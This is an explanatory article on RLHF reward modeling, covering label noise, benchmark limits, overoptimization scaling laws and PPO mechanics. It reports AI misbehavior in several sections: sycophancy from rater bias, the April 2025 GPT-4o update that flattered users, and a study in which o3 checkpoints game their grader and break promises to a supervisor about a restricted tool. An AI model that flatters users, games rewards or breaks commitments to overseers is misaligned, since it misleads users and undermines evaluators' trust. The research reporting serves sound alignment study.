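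### Errors that lean one way

Suppose 60% of careful labelers would choose the shorter of two answers. Some labelers mistake length for quality, so 30% of those who should choose the shorter answer choose the longer one, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The shorter answer then wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores the longer one higher. This bias reverses any true preference for the shorter answer between 50% and 71%.

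Errors that favor neither answer can also reverse which one the reward model prefers, if they are more common on some prompts than others. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each pair contains a confident answer and a hedged one. On easy questions, labelers make no mistakes and choose the hedged answer 30% of the time. On hard questions, careful labelers would choose it 90% of the time, but the answers are difficult to check and 40% of the labels are wrong, so it wins only 58% of the time. Overall, the hedged answer should win 60% of comparisons but wins 44%. A reward model that applies the same bonus or penalty to hedging on every question will therefore penalize it when it should reward it, even though most labels on both kinds of question are correct.

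A large network may avoid this reversal by learning to treat easy and hard questions differently, but that doesn't help if most labels on a prompt are wrong. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.6$, for example, the better answer wins only 42% of the time.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken, can result from bias that raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters tend to prefer answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward tends to score those answers higher. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them can create this bias, so a developer could audit those pairs first. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to working conditions as another source of shared bias, since they can push many raters in the same direction.

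### What one score per answer cannot represent

A reward model can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of people may prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match these majorities, the reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

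Suppose each of three answers wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons overall. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives all three the same score, because it has to predict as many wins for each answer as there are in the data, and equal scores predict that each answer wins half the time. Taking majority votes first doesn't help, because each answer then beats one rival every time and loses to the other every time, so it still wins half overall.

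If the pairs are not equally common, the scores depend on which comparisons the developers collected. With twice as many A–B comparisons as comparisons of either other pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A scores highest, though two thirds of people prefer C to it. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes, earlier work proved that fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, but cyclic preferences don't follow that model.

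A single score also hides how divided people are. An answer that half of users love and half hate can get the same score as one that everybody finds acceptable.

### What benchmark accuracy measures

Noisy labels in a test set limit how accurate a reward model can appear. The label-flip formula applies again, with true accuracy in place of $p$. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 80%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. Measured differences between reward models shrink too, so true accuracies of 85% and 95% show up as 71% and 77%.

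*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested a range of generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. All of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 60% and 70% on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, and between 82% and 94% on RewardBench 2. Noisy or divided human labels would explain the gap by limiting the score a model can reach on PPE-Preference, though *R-Align* did not test this explanation.

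In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid subjective labels. For example, they used code to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and they checked every mathematics item by hand. For most of the 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Malik and colleagues then examined whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They first tested best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models choosing from 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were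 about equally good. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had started from a different model than the policy had. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using its weights.

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against two generative reward models with almost identical accuracy. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the judges' correct verdicts were based on sound reasons. In one example, a judge correctly ranked a sympathetic answer above a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer used bullet points.

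| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The explanation is plausible because a policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. But the comparison covers only two judges, and Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, which may also have helped.

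Other studies found similar results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and PPO results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlations for two alternative benchmarks were 0.03 and 0.14. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the better judge depended on when training stopped. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained against a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

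*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy predicts so little. In a simplified model of RL, the push towards an answer equals its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and every other answer has a reward of 0. The average reward is then 0.31, so the push is 0.145 towards the mediocre answer and only 0.007 towards the excellent one, and the policy may get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer gains probability.

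A reward model's errors on answers that the policy almost never produces make little difference, at least initially. Plain accuracy counts these errors as much as any others. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is, and these usually predicted RLHF results better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Training on noisy labels

The simplest repair is to include the flip rate in the loss. Writing $\Delta$ for the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss becomes

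$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This undoes the shrinkage if flips are random and the developer knows or can estimate $e$. The 10% chance of a random response that Christiano and colleagues assumed corresponds to $e = 0.05$. In simulations with uniformly random flips, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model of this kind had a relative error of 0.385, compared with 0.381 for a method that weights comparisons by their reliability. Any substantial advantage from more elaborate methods would therefore have to come from handling noise that isn't uniform.

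With several labels per pair, developers can train on soft labels, which keep the split instead of the majority verdict. If a share $\bar c$ of annotators prefers the first answer, and $\Delta$ is now its score minus the second answer's, the loss is

$$-\bar c\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\bar c)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With soft labels, which record the share of votes each response received, a 3-to-2 vote gives a target reward gap of 0.41, whereas a majority label would keep pushing the gap up. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found no consistent gain in accuracy from soft labels. On one dataset, soft labels lowered accuracy on the original RewardBench from 75.9% to 71.7% but raised it on PPE-Preference from 57.1% to 59.3%. In PPO, policies trained against the majority-label reward model soon got worse, while those trained against the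 soft-label model held up better.

Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is, which requires several votes per pair and a record of who cast them. Each vote is for the first answer, for the second, or for a tie. For every annotator $j$, their method estimates a table $C^{(j)}$ of how often that person gives each vote $k$ when the true preference is $t$. It alternates between two steps. Given the tables, it computes the probability of each possible true preference for pair $i$:

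$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common preference $t$ is overall, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote. It then re-estimates the tables from these probabilities and repeats until they stop changing.

The method drops probable ties and gives each remaining pair a weight of $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant and $s$ measures how much the annotators agree. The value of $s$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, and reliable annotators count more toward it. With $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable annotators, a 5-to-0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-to-2 vote gets 0.51. Huang and colleagues apply the weight to the DPO loss and don't train a reward model, but it could also be applied to a reward model's loss.

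This method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Discarding the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence raised Llama's score to 45.2%, so about half of the gain is possible without estimating reliability. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it may misclassify an annotator with consistent minority values as careless.

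Fang and colleagues give every answer a spread $s$ as well as an average score $r$. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that state whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. An answer that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. The training loss adds the error on these labels to the error on the comparisons.

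Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with ordinary soft labels to 80.4% with bars judged by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but accuracy on the human votes in PPE-Preference fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from modeling the spread. The method also kept PPO stable, though Fang and colleagues measured quality with another reward model instead of people.

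Ordinal ratings record how much better an answer is, for example "slightly" or "significantly". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn thresholds $\zeta$ that divide the score gap into levels. If a level lies between thresholds $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_b$, the loss for a pair at that level is

$$-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_b - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_a - \Delta)\big]$$

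where $\Delta$ is again the first answer's score minus the second's. A penalty on large thresholds keeps them from growing without limit. On HelpSteer2, the best version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on RewardBench to 84.3%, from 80.2% for the best of three simpler ways to use the ratings. With Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, the same version did worse than the best simpler method. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap on wrong verdicts fell by 87% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Some of that may only reflect a smaller scale, since the penalty on thresholds tends to keep scores small too. Shifting every rating by one level hardly affected performance, but such a shift never turns a preference into its opposite.

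Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Their method needs a label for each single answer, a fixed numerical representation of its text, and a rough estimate of the noise rate. The cost of matching label $i$ to the reward model's prediction $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ represents the text, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ measures their difference. The matching covers only a share $\kappa$ of the data, ideally about one minus the noise rate, and leaves out the most expensive matches. These tend to be labels that conflict with the predictions for similar answers. If $T_{ij}$ is the amount matched, the training loss is $\sum_{ij} T_{ij}\,\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$.

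After Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets, the method reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, though the best existing methods already reached 0.066. Policies trained against the resulting reward model also scored higher on safety, with scores rising from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when noise resembles a genuine pattern, for example when annotators share a preference for long answers.

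Soft labels and reliability estimates have the same limit. Correcting a bias that most annotators share requires information from outside the group, such as a fact-check or a better-informed judge.

### Replacing the labelers

Developers could avoid many of these problems by using a language model instead of people to label the data. A model doesn't get tired and costs little to run repeatedly, but its errors are more likely to repeat across a whole dataset. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected the AI-labeled dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

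AI judges can also be easy to sway. Wu had language models choose between two answers, then told them the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. Normal training pipelines don't include this kind of pushback, and most of the models were older or smaller, but the result suggests that a verdict can depend on how someone asks for it.

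Training a judge to give correct verdicts doesn't ensure that its reasons are sound. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only on whether its verdicts matched the labels, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, that share fell to 29.2%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the judge's reasons against them, so the result partly measures agreement with Gemini. The training data also included human preferences from HelpSteer3, so human labelers still influenced the judge.

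AI judges can work well where developers can check them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Throughout RL training, the researchers checked its estimates against an answer key, using 25,600 answers per run. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the judge scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But these tasks had known answers and the policy was small, so the result doesn't show that a judge would be equally reliable about tact or good advice.

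Written rubrics can reduce disagreement about what "helpful" means, because the developer decides which criteria count, but judges can still misapply those criteria. For the safety part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers with rubrics, and still checked every example by hand. Rubrics can also omit important criteria. Suppose a rubric for explaining why bread rises requires only that the answer name the gas and stay under 100 words. Every judge who follows it will give full marks to an answer that does both but gets the role of yeast wrong.

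Verifiable rewards remove disagreement on the question they check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that rules, unlike learned reward models, need no retraining as the policy improves. Verifiable rewards still contain errors, and repeating a check gives the same wrong result each time. Shang and colleagues point out that checks on mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, while tests of code cover only some of the ways it can fail.

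A correct check can also provide too little information. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing for RL to learn from. Partial credit is a possible solution, but Shang and colleagues found it can backfire when the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. The policy then moves towards the partly correct answers, as it did towards the mediocre answer in the example above.

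## Optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward

A reward model that is usually right can still ruin a policy, because RL favors high-scoring answers, including ones the reward model overrates. Past some point, most of the remaining gains in score come from these errors. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while real quality falls.

### Why RL finds overrated answers

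The RL objective with a KL penalty has a known best solution. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the score:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them the same probability, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 too high. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy produces the overrated answer $e^5 \approx 148$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio is about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with $1/\beta$.

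A real advantage of 0.5 would have the same effect as the error. During a run, developers usually watch the average score and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both rise whether the policy is getting better or only finding more of the reward model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways that optimizing against an imperfect reward goes wrong. The mildest is noise. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the quality. If an answer scores 3 points above average, its true quality is expected to be only $3 \times 1/(1+0.5) = 2$ points above average. The score overstates the gain, but expected quality still rises with the score.

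Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in the preference pairs, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps making its answers longer well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

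### The scaling law of 2022

Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO against one of the smaller models and used the gold model's scores to measure the true quality of the policy's answers.

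The gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how quickly the errors catch up. The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. As an illustration, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$:

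| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a team that stops anywhere between KL 4 and KL 16 keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain. Beyond KL 16, the gain falls steeply. For any $a$ and $b$, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

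Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the example, lowering $b$ to 0.4 would move the peak out to KL 20 and raise it to 1.79. More labels also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels improved the true reward substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once did not improve it. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect, since the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL for a policy with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion.

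The gold model is also the experiment's main weakness. Its scores are correct by definition, so the setup leaves out every error that human labelers make, such as preferring answers with dead links. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the law might not hold for policies that could.

### What later work confirmed and revised

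The same curve also describes overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, with half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. So overoptimization isn't limited to PPO, and policies can exploit features other than length.

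Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed, the best achievable gain is roughly at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons say something about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$, the labels can't support any further gain, so additional KL only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

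Collecting more labels is therefore an expensive way to make room for optimization. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to the useful KL budget. In the experiments, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplied $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 1.4. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. The researchers selected and reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model. They did not train a policy with RL or use human labels, and RL tends to need more KL for the same gain, so the 2.3 figure is not a guide for setting up a PPO run.

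Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in reward is exactly proportional to the square root of the KL only when scores are normally distributed. Earlier work had treated it as proportional in general. Their exact expression for the limit on this gain can be estimated from the reference model's answers before any training, so developers can compare a run with it. On safety and summarization tasks, PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a variant of PPO) all gained much less reward than the limit for their KL, while best-of-N sampling came close to it. The same KL can therefore correspond to different gains in reward under different algorithms, as Gao and colleagues had already found when they compared PPO with best-of-N sampling.

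### The tuning problem

A developer who knew the true-reward curve would stop at its peak. In practice, where a run ends up on the curve depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of updates.

Suppose training runs until the policy settles at the ideal solution for its $\beta$. If the reference model's answers have normally distributed scores with standard deviation $s$, the KL at that point is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ and the average score has risen by $s^2/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ thus quadruples the KL. With $s = 1$ and the illustrative curve from above, three choices of $\beta$ give:

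| $\beta$ | Final KL | Rise in the reward model's score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| 0.26 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

The run with $\beta = 0.1$ has by far the highest score of the three, but it has lost nearly all of its real gain. In this example, setting the coefficient too high does much less harm than setting it too low. The numbers don't transfer directly to real training runs, because real scores are not normally distributed and PPO does not reach the ideal solution. But the example shows why a coefficient from one project can fail in another. If a new reward model's scores have twice the standard deviation, the same $\beta$ allows four times the KL.

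Most teams stop training before the policy settles, so they have to search for the stopping point again when they change the learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew at a steady pace. If $d$ rises by 0.01 per update, the illustrative curve peaks at update 272. If a higher learning rate doubles that pace, the curve peaks at update 136, and a team that still stops at update 272 gets a gain of 0.83 instead of 1.36.

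It isn't clear that the KL penalty does more than slow this process down. In the 2022 experiments, true reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It also raised the reward model's score at a given KL without measurably improving the true reward, which makes that score even more misleading. Gao and colleagues ran their other experiments with no penalty, but they suspected that their finding about the penalty was sensitive to their settings. A penalty does at least make the policy drift less if a run goes on too long.

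### Fresh labels, ensembles and human checks

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, can push the peak further out. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true gain increases by

$$b\,d\,\ln k$$

At $d = 2.72$ in the example, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30, and four rounds would raise it to 3.24. This calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for very many short rounds. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed least when both answers came from the same RL policy, so later rounds may have noisier labels, and $a$ and $b$ may not stay the same. Fresh labels also don't reduce the ordinary noise that affects $a$.

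An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Suppose one model out of four overrates an answer by 0.5 and the other three score it correctly. The average is then only 0.125 too high, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy overproduces the answer by a factor of 3.5, compared with 148 if the faulty model were used alone. If all four overrate it by 0.5, the factor is still 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with unbiased errors, a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward, but that errors the models share remain. They connect these shared errors to the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed experimentally in 2023. Reward models that learn from the same labels will share whatever biases the labelers had, so an ensemble helps most with errors that arise by chance in training a particular network.

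Neither remedy locates the peak. To find it, people have to compare answers from several checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with the reference model's, on prompts that training did not use. About 400 comparisons give a win rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a checkpoint that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 57% takes about 2,000 comparisons for each. That precision isn't worth paying for near the flat top of the curve, and a few hundred comparisons per checkpoint should be enough to catch a steep decline.

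Human checks fail, however, if the people doing the checking like the very thing the policy is exploiting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT. It finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

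OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's RL stage as combining many reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

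This can happen even when the main signal has no fault. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.74. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests, including the automatic evaluations and A/B tests, in which the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly" off, but the company launched it because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just been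 added to the reward, so a model that exploited the bias in those ratings would also do well in the tests.

OpenAI then made sycophancy evaluations part of its launch process. It promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to add an early testing phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, and list known limitations in release notes.

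This case is the closest evidence here to everyday RLHF, since real people supplied the signal and a real product got worse. But it comes from a company's "early assessment" of its own mistake. OpenAI didn't give the signals' weights or results from removing them one at a time, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is also unclear whether the update had passed a peak like those in Gao and colleagues' curves, because the new mix of rewards may have favored flattery from the first step.

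### Policies that track the grader

In all these examples, a policy can exploit the reward without representing it. Training makes flattery more common simply because flattery scores well. A more capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it in checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training.

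A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. Describing only the grader's preferences would not have worked, because the model might infer that users share them.

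They also tried a conflict that matters more. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

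The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also trended upward during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. In a reasonable check of the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively, and the method identified the right party for each on a set of short programming tasks.

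This result does not show that training on human preferences produces reward-seeking. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, and the evidence about growth over training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to rewards in conversation. But the result raises a concern about held-out checks that also applies to RLHF. The late checkpoint looked very honest when it believed honesty earned reward, so good behavior in an evaluation may depend on what the model believes the evaluators are grading. The result also gives more weight to Gao and colleagues' warning about policies that can manipulate a reward deliberately.

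*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. Suppose a run has 10,000 rollouts. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to earn reward if the rollouts are split evenly over 10 environments, but only 10 chances if they are split over 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 rollouts either way. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

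This is awkward for developers, since adding variety is a standard way to stop a policy from relying on narrow tricks. The implication for RLHF is less direct because a single reward model usually scores every prompt. If it overrates length or agreement everywhere, those habits earn reward throughout training, and a policy can learn them without any concept of a grader. By the same logic, we would expect more flattery and padding as well as more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations, for example by giving two copies of a chat model opposite beliefs about whether human raters reward agreement. So far they have applied it only to code and a few tests of honesty.

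## The PPO update and its many settings

A team with a good reward model still has to get the RL step to work. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses scored answers to update the policy's weights. At least seven of its settings matter, and a bad value for one of them can stall training or badly degrade the policy.

### One step of PPO

The policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the software records the probability of every sampled token. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens.

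The software then computes a reward for every token. It subtracts the KL penalty, $\beta\log[\pi(y_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)]$, at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. If an answer has three tokens with log ratios of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, its score is 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rewards are −0.05, −0.10 and 1.05.

Next comes the advantage of each token, which estimates how much better the answer turned out after that token than one would have expected before it. The expectation comes from the value model, which predicts the reward still to come. If $V_t$ is its prediction just before token $t$, the surprise at that token is

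$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and the prediction after the last token is 0. With predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, the three surprises are 0.05, −0.40 and 0.65. PPO usually combines them by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which also counts later surprises but gives them less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

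With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are 0.26, 0.22 and 0.65, so training encourages all three tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, they are 0.05, −0.40 and 0.65, so training discourages the second token. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend more on the value model's predictions and less on the outcome of a single answer, which is noisy. In long answers, they depend heavily on the value model even at $\lambda = 0.95$, because the final surprise adds only 0.6% of its size to the advantage of a token 100 places earlier.

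Finally, the software divides the batch into groups of answers and takes a gradient step on each, often going through the batch several times. It trains the value model on the same answers.

### What clipping does

After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the change with a ratio $\rho_t$, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and maximizes the average over tokens of

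$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ or below $1-\epsilon$ with that limit. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token's ratio has reached 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which stays the same when the ratio changes slightly, so the token gets no further gradient. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so training keeps pushing the token's probability down. Clipping therefore stops updates that would move the ratio further past the limit, but allows updates that would bring it back.

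On the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Clipping also can't guarantee that a ratio stays within the limits, because the same weights determine every token's probability and an update for one token changes the probabilities of others.

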